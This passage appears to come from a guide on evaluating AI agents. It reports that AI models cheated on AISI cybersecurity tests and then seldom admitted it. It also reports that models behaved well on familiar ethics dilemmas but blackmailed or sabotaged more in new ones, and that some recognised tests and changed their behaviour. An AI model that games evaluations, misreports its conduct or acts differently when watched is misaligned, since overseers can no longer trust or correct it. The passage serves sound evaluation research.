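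Asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for testing the evaluation function, because the agent may not admit it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

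### When agents learn or recognise the test

A test loses its value if a model has been trained on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 would resort to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. They then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well in similar dilemmas, and the rate of misconduct fell from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts reduced it to about 1%.

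As the last section noted, results on separate audits did not improve as much as the test scores. Training on ethical advice did as well on the test with one twenty-eighth as much text, and gave the best overall result on an audit. The problem also affected a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on dilemmas similar to the test makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much.

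The same thing can happen to the hand-ranked cases from the first test. A designer who adjusts the evaluation function until it ranks them all correctly needs new cases to check whether the function has improved.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, in which models sometimes did this. Anthropic has made its tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real internal transcripts. It acknowledges that its measures of recognition are imperfect, so models may be recognising tests more often than researchers can tell. Monitoring agents after deployment could catch some of what the tests miss, but this may be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-deployment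 tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening.
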